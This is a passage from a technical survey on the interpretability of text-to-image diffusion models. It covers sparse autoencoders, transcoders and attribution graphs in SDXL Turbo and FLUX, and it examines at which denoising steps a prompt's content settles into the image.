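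Another test blocked the new picture from attending to the reference in the early blocks and then removed the reference from the computation, so the reference could affect the picture only through the text tokens. In the examples, a cartoon style survived if the text could attend to the reference until the eighth block, and a colour survived if it could do so until the tenth of the later blocks, which share weights between text and image. Each disappeared when the reference was removed earlier.

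Copying the padding tokens transferred a colour or style in FLUX.2, but copying the template tokens in Qwen-Image never turned the apple into a banana. The kind of content may explain part of the difference. A colour or style can apply to whatever the image tokens already represent, but a banana needs a shape and a position, and the image tokens in Li and colleagues' test still represented an apple.

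## Can the route from word to image be traced through individual features?

Copying a token's vector from one run to another moves everything in it. When Ge and colleagues copied padding vectors between runs of FLUX.2, they transferred the colour of the reference image along with whatever else those vectors held. The outputs of layers and heads are also mixtures. To follow "apple" alone from the prompt to the picture, we first have to split an activation into the concepts it represents.

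The obvious parts of an activation are its individual numbers, or neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler et al., 2024) explains this by superposition, in which a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations instead of as a single neuron. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but it has room for at least $e^{d\epsilon^2/8}$ directions whose dot products with one another are at most $\epsilon$. With $d = 1{,}280$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, that is about 1.8 million. These directions can interfere with one another, because an activation along one also points slightly along many others. The interference is tolerable if only a few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case in a small patch of a picture.

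### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for these directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the saved activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of coefficients $s$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i s_i f_i$$

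Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $f_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $i$. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert s \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients and $\lambda$ sets how much each one costs. Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, so many SAEs penalise the sum of the coefficients' sizes instead. Surkov and colleagues kept the $k$ largest coefficients at each position and set the others to zero. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a variant that keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so a crowded patch can have more active features than a plain one.

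The training uses no labels. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the images and patches where its coefficient is highest. The name is therefore a hypothesis about what the feature represents, which researchers can test by adding or removing the feature during generation.

### Composition, detail and texture in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. They switched off each block in turn, judged the pictures by eye, and chose the four blocks with the largest effect: down.2.1 in the shrinking half, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half.

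For each block, they trained SAEs on its update, the difference between its output and its input. They collected the updates from one-step generations for 1.5 million captions. Each block works on a 16 × 16 grid, so this gave 384 million vectors per block. Their main SAEs have 5,120 features, of which 10 or 160 can be active at a position. Although trained only on one-step generations, the SAEs also reconstructed activations well in the four-step process and in the original Stable Diffusion XL with 20 steps.

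The researchers turned a feature on by adding a multiple of its direction to the block's update at chosen positions, and turned it off by subtracting one. With guidance in Stable Diffusion XL, adding the feature to both the run with the prompt and the run without the prompt largely cancelled the effect, so they added it to the first and subtracted it from the second.

For the prompt "A cinematic shot of a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at ...", turning off features in down.2.1 removed whole elements of the scene, such as the strings of lights or the people in the background. Features in up.0.0 responded to local details such as collars and the buttons on the suit, while those in up.0.1 changed light, shadow and fur. Features in mid.0 were active in consistent places, such as the left side of faces, but changing them had little visible effect.

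They backed up these impressions with three scores, averaged over each block's features. The first is the CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature. For the second, they activated each feature alone with an empty prompt and compared the picture with the word "texture". The third measures how much the colours vary in the area where a feature is active.

| Block | Similarity, SAE features | Similarity, neurons | Match to "texture" | Colour variation |
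|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random pictures | 0.57 | – | 0.13 | 90.7 |

The features are more specific than neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0. Features in up.0.1 have the most uniform colours and look the most like textures, scoring higher than photographs of real textures (0.18). Strengthening or weakening one of these features changed the picture three to five times as much where the feature was active as elsewhere. The ratio was only about 1.3 for down.2.1, as we would expect of a block that arranges the whole scene.

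In a second test, researchers moved features between two runs with the same noise and slightly different prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". They used a segmentation program to outline the animals, then moved the features that differed most between the two outlined areas. Across 296 examples in nine categories, moving SAE features brought the picture closer to the second prompt than moving neurons did for the same amount of overall change. It also worked better than moving the whole activation, except when the task was to delete an object.

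Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background or style came from up.0.1, and most of those for objects, content and pose came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, despite its large effect on composition. The test may understate that block's importance, because it only detects differences between two runs, and runs with the same noise and nearly the same prompt tend to have similar compositions.

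The division partly agrees with LocoGen's search, which gave a few layers a different prompt. If we number the 70 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion XL in the order of computation, LocoGen's style window lies in up.0.1, but its object window lies in down.2.1 rather than up.0.0. The choice of object may depend on the text that enters early, while the detailed features that distinguish a pig from a bunny appear later.

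### Features in FLUX and other transformers

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the image tokens of FLUX.1-schnell, the fast version of FLUX.1. At first more than 99% of the features were dead, or almost never active, because a few dozen directions contain most of the variation in FLUX's residual stream and the features mainly represented those. After the researchers rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, fewer than 30% were dead.

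They then had a vision-language model describe each feature from the pictures that activated it most, and tested whether the description could be used to identify other such pictures. SAE features generally scored higher than MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored exceptionally well. The features gave more limited control over the image, since adding one for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced a related image.

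In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between describing activations and controlling pictures. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers. One SAE's reconstruction explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of the SAE's features. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't mean that an SAE has found many usable concepts.

They also tested whether a single feature is enough to make an edit. For a request such as "red dress", their method compares the text with the patches that activate each feature, selects the best match, and adds that feature's direction within the outline of the dress. In 1,000 cases, the best SAEs achieved up to 86% of the improvement from adding the full difference between a run whose prompt included the edit and one whose prompt did not. Comparing "red dress" with plain "dress" helped select features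 for the colour instead of the garment. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the same network, SigLIP 2, chose the features and scored the results, and because the researchers used the best of several strengths for each picture.

### Why tracing a route needs transcoders

SAEs can show that a text position represents "dog" and that an image position represents fur, but not how the text feature leads to the image feature. The MLP layers between them combine many inputs nonlinearly, so the effect of one SAE feature on another through an MLP varies from input to input.

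A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It uses a small number of active features to predict the MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. The transcoder's features make up the computation, and researchers can calculate how much each contributes to later features. Researchers first used this method on language models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3, which also processes images.

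Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, brought the method to MM-DiTs. Their main model was FLUX.1-schnell, which they ran with four denoising steps. It has 19 blocks with separate weights for text and image, called double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks with shared weights. They trained one transcoder for the text MLP and one for the image MLP in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all. Each has 49,152 features and computes

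$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\tilde x$ is the MLP's input $x$, rescaled and shifted to suit the current noise level, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The training loss is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\rVert^2}{\text{variance of MLP}(x)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

with $\lVert z\rVert_1$ for the sum of the activations. Dividing by the variance is necessary because typical MLP outputs differ about thirteenfold in size between blocks and steps. The adjustment for noise level made little difference to the image transcoders, but without it one text transcoder had twice the error and another needed almost five times as many active features.

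At the end of training, the error was 4–30% of the variance for image transcoders and about 1% or less for text transcoders. In six comparisons, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders at once, FLUX's images kept the same general composition and style, but textures and small objects changed.

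The features Mazur and colleagues inspected became more abstract with depth. In block 6, text features responded to particular phrases, such as "crochet teddy bear", and image features to edges or red areas. In block 12, image features responded to cat eyes, hands gripping something, reflections and shadows. By block 18, most of the inspected text features responded only to the end-of-sequence marker, while image features responded to the layout of the scene. They suggest that the prompt's content has moved into the image stream by then. They selected the features with a score that favours strong, distinctive activations, so these examples don't show how interpretable the whole set is.

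### An exact sum for one feature

Suppose the prompt asks for a white stop sign but FLUX draws a red one, and we want to know why an image feature for red is active at one patch. Mazur and colleagues run the model once, save its activations, and build a simplified copy that gives the same output for that prompt, noise and denoising step.

The copy keeps the attention weights at their saved values, so each attention layer becomes a fixed weighted average of its inputs. It also keeps the divisor in every normalization layer at its saved value. A transcoder replaces each MLP, and the difference between their outputs is added back as a constant error term. As long as the same features stay active, the computation between one feature and the next is linear.

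Let $h^*$ be the value of the red feature before its ReLU. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, which is the change in $h^*$ per unit of change in the residual stream at each earlier block and position. A source feature with activation $z$ and decoder direction $f$ then contributes

$$A = z\,(g \odot \text{gate})^{T} f$$

where the gate is the vector that scales the MLP's output, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Error terms and the model's input vectors contribute in a similar way, without an activation as a factor. All the contributions add up exactly:

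$$h^* - b = \sum_{\text{sources}} A$$

The constant $b$ contains the parts that don't depend on any source, such as the layers' learned offsets. Because attention can carry a text position's content to an image position, the sum includes text features as sources of an image feature. The method was designed to find these links from word to image.

This example uses invented numbers and vectors with two entries. The gradient is (1, 0.5) at both text positions and the gate is (0.5, 1), so their entry-by-entry product is (0.5, 0.5). A feature for red objects has activation 4 on "stop sign" and direction (0.6, 0.8), so each unit of activation contributes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. A feature for white has activation 3 and direction (−1, 0), so each unit contributes −0.5.

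| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-object feature on "stop sign" | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| White feature on "white" | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Transcoder errors | – | – | 0.6 |
| Input vectors | – | – | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.3 |

If $b$ is −0.3, $h^*$ is 2.0 and the red feature is active. Without the red-object feature, $h^*$ would be −0.8, and the ReLU would set the red feature to zero. This assumes that removing the red-object feature leaves the attention weights and all other features unchanged, which is true in the simplified copy but not in FLUX.

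### From sums to a graph

The sum includes only direct contributions, which pass through attention and the residual stream but not through another MLP. To trace what activated the red-object feature, the program repeats the calculation with that feature as the target. The result is an attribution graph, in which features are nodes and contributions are connections with positive or negative weights.

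Tracing every source would take too long, so the program estimates how strongly each newly found feature affects the original target, traces the 50 most influential, updates its estimates, and repeats until it has made 1,000 backward passes. It combines the untraced features into extra error terms. One graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics processor.

A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because a feature counts as a separate node at each position. Adding up each feature's contributions over all positions reduces this to about 900, though opposite effects at different positions can cancel. Pruning keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence within each stream, and then the connections that account for 98% of what remains. The median pruned graph still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections, so people have to group similar features and choose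 which part of the graph to interpret.

Even before pruning, the graph leaves out many small contributions, so its total differs from the exact sum by an average of about 8% for image features and 5% for text features. The real model may also behave differently from the simplified copy. Mazur and colleagues tested this by removing single features at single positions in the original FLUX and measuring how other features changed. Across 86 graphs, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for graphs targeting image features and 0.55 for those targeting text features. The graphs are therefore useful for identifying which effects are large, but they don't reliably predict each one.

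### Baseball bats, dogs and cats

Mazur and colleagues used the graphs to choose features and multiplied those features' activations by a factor $\alpha$ during generation. Negative factors reverse a feature's effect. Raters who didn't know which intervention had been used compared each altered picture with an unaltered one and answered a fixed question. They labelled 4,099 pairs in ten experiments, five with three raters each and five with one.

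For "a baseball bat on a table", the researchers compared two sets of five text features. The concept features are active on "baseball bat", and the context features respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". The context features appear in the graph even though they are not active on "baseball bat". Only active features can enter a graph, so they were presumably active elsewhere in the text, perhaps in the padding.

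With $\alpha = -15$, reversing the context features often left a plain wooden stick. In 87.5% of 48 pictures, the object kept its shape but was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat, compared with 27.1% when the concept features were reversed. Reversing the concept features replaced or removed the object more often (45.8%, compared with 6.3% for the context features). When both sets were reversed, a recognisable bat remained in 2.1% of pictures.

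The size of the first effect depends on the rater. When a vision-language model rated the same pictures, the context result was 37.5%, because the model still classified many of the sticks as bats. Its ratings also showed this effect more often for the context features than for the concept features, so the two sets do seem to differ, but perhaps by much less than the human labels suggest.

Connections in the graph can also be negative. Nguyen and colleagues had found weights in Stable Diffusion that seem to suppress a concept, and the graph of a cat feature in FLUX contained a text feature that does something similar. It is active on the word "dog" and has many negative connections, which hold down cat features. Mazur and colleagues tested it on 36 pictures from prompts about dogs:

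| Intervention | Pictures in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Reverse the suppressing feature alone, $\alpha = -60$ | 0% |
| Reverse the dog features alone, $\alpha = -60$ | 2.8% |
| Reverse the dog features at $\alpha = -20$ and the suppressing feature at $\alpha = -30$ | 36.1% |

Reversing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of the 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. The combination suggests that the model both represents the dog and suppresses the cat. But the last row also uses a weaker factor for the dog features, which may have left the picture intact enough for another animal to appear. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressing feature. Reversing the dog features alone at −20 would have helped isolate it.

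For the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of the red image feature contained text features for "left". Swapping the two objects replaced these with features for "right". Strengthening the features for "right" and reversing those for "left" by a factor of 10 moved the red object to the right half in 85% of 80 pictures. The result depended heavily on the factor. At 3, the arrangement almost never changed, and at 30, most pictures were no longer recognisable.

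### Correcting the colour of a stop sign

When asked for a white stop sign or a black ladybird, FLUX often draws it in red. The graph of the red image feature shows why. Text features associated with red objects contribute positively and the feature for the requested colour contributes negatively, but the positive contributions are often stronger. For three such prompts, reversing the red feature alone corrected a minority of the pictures. Also reversing three of the associated text features gave the right colour in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt.

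Changing four features could work better than changing one, regardless of which features they are. To test this, Mazur and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the other three features, using eight prompts with 30 starting noises each and $\alpha = -80$ throughout. One person labelled the results, shown here in per cent.

| Features reversed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
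|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Red and the three most active on the prompt's words | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Red and the three that stand out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Red and the three most often active together with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Red and three from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph's advantage in colour over co-activation, the method in the row above it, is not statistically significant. Its main benefit is that it destroyed fewer objects, but this is uncertain too. Of the roughly 33 objects that the graph's features destroyed, 30 came from a single prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", so the result depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. Measured with the vision-language model, the difference in destroyed objects was smaller, at 2.5 percentage points,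 and not significant.

The evidence from other models is stronger. Mazur and colleagues trained new transcoders for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and had the vision-language model judge the pictures. Among cases where the unaltered model had drawn the object in red, features from the graph corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1-dev, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. They destroyed 7.2% of the objects, compared with 31.3% for co-activation. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, features from the graph corrected 65.7%, compared with 41.4% for co-activation, but still destroyed a third of the objects.

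### Failures between text and image

Some prompts seem to fail even though the text stream contains a suitable feature. For "a room without a cat", FLUX has a text feature that is active on "without" and "empty". Amplifying it and related features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while reversing the features for "cat" removed the cat every time. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that the negation doesn't reach the image. However, a feature that responds to "empty" need not represent the absence of a cat in particular, so the text stream may never have combined the negation with "cat".

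Features for numbers behave differently, and seem to push the count up or down without specifying an exact value. When the prompt asked for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the feature for "three" lowered this to 4.3, and amplifying "seven" raised it to 8.1. But amplifying "five" raised it to 6.4, further from the requested number.

### The shift from text to image

Mazur and colleagues also traced 20 image features at each denoising step and measured what share of the attribution in each graph came from text sources. They compared the models at similar noise levels. The table gives the text share in per cent.

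| Stage | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| About 75% noise | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| About 50% noise | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| About 25% noise | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

In FLUX.1-schnell, these stages are the four denoising steps, and most of the change happens between the first and the second. Stable Diffusion 3.5 relies on the text for longer. Much of its remaining text share comes directly from the text encoder's vectors rather than from features in the denoising network.

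The prompt's content can persist even as the text share falls. By the second step, the latent contains a rough cat that the text helped to produce, and the cat's influence appears in the graph as coming from the image. The decline does match the result of an intervention on FLUX.1-schnell, in which reversing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 pictures, while reversing them during the last two steps never removed it. This fits other evidence that the prompt matters most early in generation.

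### What the graphs leave out

Each graph explains only one feature at one position and one denoising step, not a whole picture, and even that explanation is incomplete. For image features, where the route from word to picture ends, earlier features account for only 46% of the total that the graph should explain. Error terms account for 30%, the model's input vectors for 12%, and pruning and small omitted contributions for the rest. For text features, earlier features account for 84%.

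Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph can show that content from "stop sign" reached a patch of the image, but it also leaves out why the patch attended to those words. In the small models that Wang and colleagues examined, the placement of an object depended on a head that attended to "above" more strongly near the top of the image. An attribution graph would include the effect of that difference in attention but not its cause.

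The graphs also stop at the sixteenth block, before the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks. Mazur and colleagues did not have the computing resources to train transcoders for the single-stream blocks. The effects of their interventions pass through all these later blocks before reaching the final picture. We can see that reversing a feature removed the cat, but the graph covers only the first part of the route.

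Mazur and colleagues found the examples through an exploratory search. They inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and pursued those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They say they kept cases whether or not the intervention later worked, and the failures with negation support this. But the search favoured features that people could easily name, so the results don't show how often a graph would explain an arbitrary word in an arbitrary prompt.

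One of their controls does suggest that the weights in a graph are informative. For prompts such as "a castle reflected in a calm pond", the strongest source by far in the graph of a reflection feature in block 12 was a similar feature in block 11. Reversing the earlier feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures and left the water intact in 38 of those. Reversing the later feature removed or weakened the reflection in 48 pictures but left the water intact in only 18. Reversing two other features in block 11, whose contributions were about 1% as large, changed none of the 85 pictures.

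## At which denoising steps is the content of the image decided?

Mazur and colleagues could remove a cat from FLUX.1-schnell's pictures during the first two of its four denoising steps, but not during the last two. Four steps are too few to show whether layout, objects and style form in a particular order, so most studies of timing use models with 25 to 50 steps.

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the entire image before the first step. Here, content therefore counts as decided once changing the prompt or the network's activations no longer alters it.

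### What each noise level allows

Random noise is about equally strong at every spatial frequency, whereas an image's broad areas of light and colour are much stronger than its fine texture. Let $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t}$ be the strength of the noise relative to the image in the latent. A component of the image that is $A$ times as strong as unit noise at the same frequency is $A/\sigma$ times as strong as the noise in the latent at that frequency.

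The example below uses invented strengths of 10 for a coarse component and 0.5 for a fine one. The noise levels come from the 32-step Stable Diffusion XL schedule used in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024).

| Point in generation | $\sigma$ | Coarse component relative to noise | Fine component relative to noise |
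|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14.61 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| After 10 steps | 5.42 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| After 26 steps | 0.28 | 36 | 1.8 |

When the noisy latent doesn't determine a detail, the prediction that minimises the training loss is an average of all the versions that would fit, which looks blurred. After 10 steps, the latent can contain the position of an apple but not the brushstrokes on it.

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion v1.5 the coarse part of the image, which they defined as the lowest 20% of frequencies, approached its final form sooner than the fine part. In their mathematical argument, they attribute the loss of signal mainly to the factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. But that factor shrinks all frequencies equally, so the order has to come from the difference in strength between coarse and fine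 components, which they also measured.

### Watching the picture form

At any step, researchers can convert the network's noise prediction into a guess at the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, decoded such guesses and compared them with the prompt using CLIP. Similarity rose steeply, then levelled off about 11% of the way through denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the guesses showed the main layout.

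CLIP can recognise a blurred apple, so these figures show when the subject becomes recognisable. The subject may still change well after that point. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) describe a case where Stable Diffusion XL was given a prompt about a dog and a cat on a sofa. An intermediate prediction contained a cat's face, but the finished picture had only a dog.

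Attention maps also settle early. Yi and colleagues found that the outlines in the cross-attention maps quickly came to resemble those in the finished picture, and in one example the shapes were visible after 10 of 50 steps. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, recorded DAAM maps separately for each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion v1.5, using 60 prompts with 16 starting noises each. They calculated how widely each map spread its attention:

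$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the word's attention at position $i$. Because a map can move without becoming more or less concentrated, they also measured the distance between maps from consecutive steps. In the example they discuss, a bird on a branch, attention was broad and shifted a lot at first, then changed little. Their interface divides generation into four phases, but they call this a convention, not a discovery about the model.

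In FLUX, *Diffusion Probe* found that the attention map for a word such as "cat" focuses in the first steps and sharpens further in deeper blocks. The maps continue to become more accurate as the noise falls. *CTCal* (2026) relies on this, using a model's maps at low noise to train its maps at high noise. But a word can match a region well only once the region has some content, so a late peak in accuracy doesn't mean the word acts late. *TSGate* (2026) treats weak early attention as a problem. In the diffusion transformers it examined, unusual prompts drew less attention from the image in early denoising, when the image has to get its overall structure from the text.

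### Switching the prompt partway

Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) ran an earlier and more direct test in *eDiff-I*, switching to a different prompt during generation. In their published example, they switched from a prompt describing a lemur with cards to one describing a lion with honey.

| Final share of steps with the new prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| 7% | No visible change |
| 30% | A mixture, with the lion and honey in place of the lemur and cards |
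| 60% | The new prompt overrides the original |

The objects could thus still change after 70% of the steps, far later than the point where CLIP similarity levels off in Yu and Lu's models. The original prompt still had some influence on the image when it was replaced at 70%, but none was visible when it was replaced at 40%. These percentages are only a rough guide, since they come from one pair of prompts and depend on how the sampler spaces its noise levels.

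Balaji and colleagues also found that attention to the text was strong at high noise and weak at low noise. They could measure this decline because their model has an extra null token, which receives most of the attention when the text receives little. In ordinary cross-attention, the weights over the text always sum to one, so their total cannot fall. The researchers concluded that the network does different work at different noise levels, and trained separate denoising networks for different noise ranges.

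### A prompt without effect, or one already used?

If the prompt seems not to matter at late denoising steps, the network may have stopped responding to it, or the latent may already contain the prompt's content, making the text redundant. Both can be true at once. A user could still change the image by changing the prompt at these steps if the text were only redundant, but not if the network ignored it.

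Removing the prompt partway through generation tests whether its content is already in the latent. If the prompt asked for an apple and one still appears in the final image, the latent must already have contained that information. Yi and colleagues generated 30,000 images for each setting, removing the prompt for the final part of generation. The table gives CLIP scores, which measure how well the images match the prompt, for two samplers, DDIM with 50 steps and DPM-Solver with 25.

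| Final share of steps without the prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DDIM | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | PixArt-α, DDIM | PixArt-α, DPM-Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.282 | 0.307 |
| 20% | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.280 | 0.307 |
| 40% | 0.309 | 0.314 | 0.257 | 0.307 |
| 60% | 0.305 | 0.311 | 0.196 | 0.294 |
| 80% | 0.282 | 0.297 | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| 100% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.149 |

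Both versions of Stable Diffusion needed little more from the prompt after 40% of the steps. PixArt-α depended on the text for longer, especially with DDIM. Its two columns differ, so a percentage of steps is hard to interpret without knowing the sampler. Removing the prompt also switched off guidance, so the losses may overstate how much the images depended on the text itself.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, found much the same in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 25 steps. When they replaced the prompt with empty text after step 10, an image of an astronaut on a horse stayed intact. When they used empty text for the first 10 steps and the prompt afterwards, the images were much worse. They also found that the output of cross-attention almost stopped changing within 5 to 10 steps.

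Cross-attention output can still contribute to the picture after it stops changing. Liu and colleagues' method for faster generation saves this output at a chosen step and reuses it at every later step. The saved output still contains content from the prompt, which may be why the method works on PixArt-α even though removing the text makes that model's images worse.

Other measurements don't separate the two explanations so well. Yi and colleagues found that the network's predictions with and without the prompt grow closer as generation proceeds. In theory, the difference between them is proportional to

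$$\nabla_{z_t} \log p(c \mid z_t)$$

the direction in which the latent would fit the prompt $c$ better. Once the latent shows an apple, the word "apple" has little left to correct, but "banana" might still produce a large difference. *ELROND* (2026) measured gradients at a prompt token and found them largest at high noise. This is closer to a test of whether the network responds, but only to small changes in the token's vector.

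The clearest evidence comes from switching to a conflicting prompt during denoising. In the eDiff-I example, new text used for the last 30% of steps still affected the image, but new text used for only the last 7% had no visible effect. Together with the removal results, this suggests that there is a long middle period when the original prompt is no longer needed but a different prompt could still change the image.

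A result from Stable Diffusion v1.5 complicates this account. Yi and colleagues replaced prompt A's end markers with prompt B's for the first part of the run, then restored the originals. Using B's markers for only the first few steps made the pictures match B almost as well as using them throughout. Restoring the full prompt A for the remaining steps did little to reverse this, whereas in eDiff-I the image followed the later prompt. The models and schedules differ, and none of these studies removes and replaces the whole prompt at the same steps of one model.

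The prompt may also affect late steps in ways these tests don't detect. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a language model to write a separate prompt for each stage of denoising, and the model learned to write longer prompts for later steps in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The extra words may improve details, but if late text had no effect, nothing in training would have kept those prompts short.

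### Guidance only at middle noise levels

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied how strongly it influenced the image. They applied guidance only within a middle range of noise levels and elsewhere set the guidance scale to 1, which means no amplification. The network still received the prompt at every step, so the experiment shows when amplifying the prompt's effect helps but can't show when the model needs the prompt.

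They measured the benefit on models that generate ImageNet pictures from class labels. The largest model's FID improved from 1.81 to 1.40 with guidance in only 6 of 32 steps, and a diffusion transformer's FID improved from 3.04 to 2.40 with guidance in 75 of 250. For a smaller model, the best range of noise levels stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps, which supports the idea that noise level matters rather than step number.

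For Stable Diffusion XL, the guidance range was chosen by eye, leaving the first 10 steps and the last 6 without guidance. Applying guidance in the earlier, noisier steps simplified the composition, oversaturated the colours and pushed images towards a few templates for each prompt. Starting it too late made the scene cluttered. Changing when it stopped had little visible effect.

Within the chosen range, a higher scale sharpened details but did not change the composition or palette. So by the tenth step, strengthening the effect of the same prompt could no longer rearrange the scene, which is consistent with the noise levels in the example above.

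The researchers also switched guidance on or off at one step at a time. This underestimated the harm, which seems to build up over consecutive steps. A step, like a layer, can look unimportant when an experiment changes it alone.

### Steering features at three stages

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) looked inside the network for content that the predicted picture doesn't yet show. They trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. They labelled the features by comparing the regions where each was active with the outlines of objects in the finished pictures, then used the labels to predict the location of each noun in 5,000 new prompts.

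At the first step, features from the middle of the U-Net predicted the objects' outlines with an IoU of about 0.26, although the network's estimate of the final image showed nothing recognisable. This score is modest, since a mask covering the whole image reached 0.21 in Tang and colleagues' DAAM tests, which used different images. Still, the activations can contain some information about layout at the first step.

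Accuracy had mostly levelled off by the middle step. After that, the features became more specific. In one picture, the predicted area for "church" came to exclude the doors and windows, probably because those regions had gained their own features.

To test when layout can still change, Tinaz and colleagues took ten objects and, for each, strengthened its features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. To test style, they added a single feature across the whole image, either for cartoons, for paintings, or for sea and sand. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the concept by any amount.

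| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change in picture after style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

The final edits had no effect on position and the middle edits had little, since an object would land in the correct quarter 25% of the time by chance. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the requested style. Middle style edits changed the look and mostly kept the arrangement, and final ones altered only minor textures.

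The comparison between stages isn't entirely even. The position edits were ten times stronger in the early stage than in the middle one. Each stage also had its own SAE, so the researchers had to find the nearest equivalent of each style feature, and a poor match could explain part of the early failure. An arbitrary change might raise the style similarity about half the time, which makes the success rates for style look better than they are, so the larger average gain in the middle stage is better evidence.

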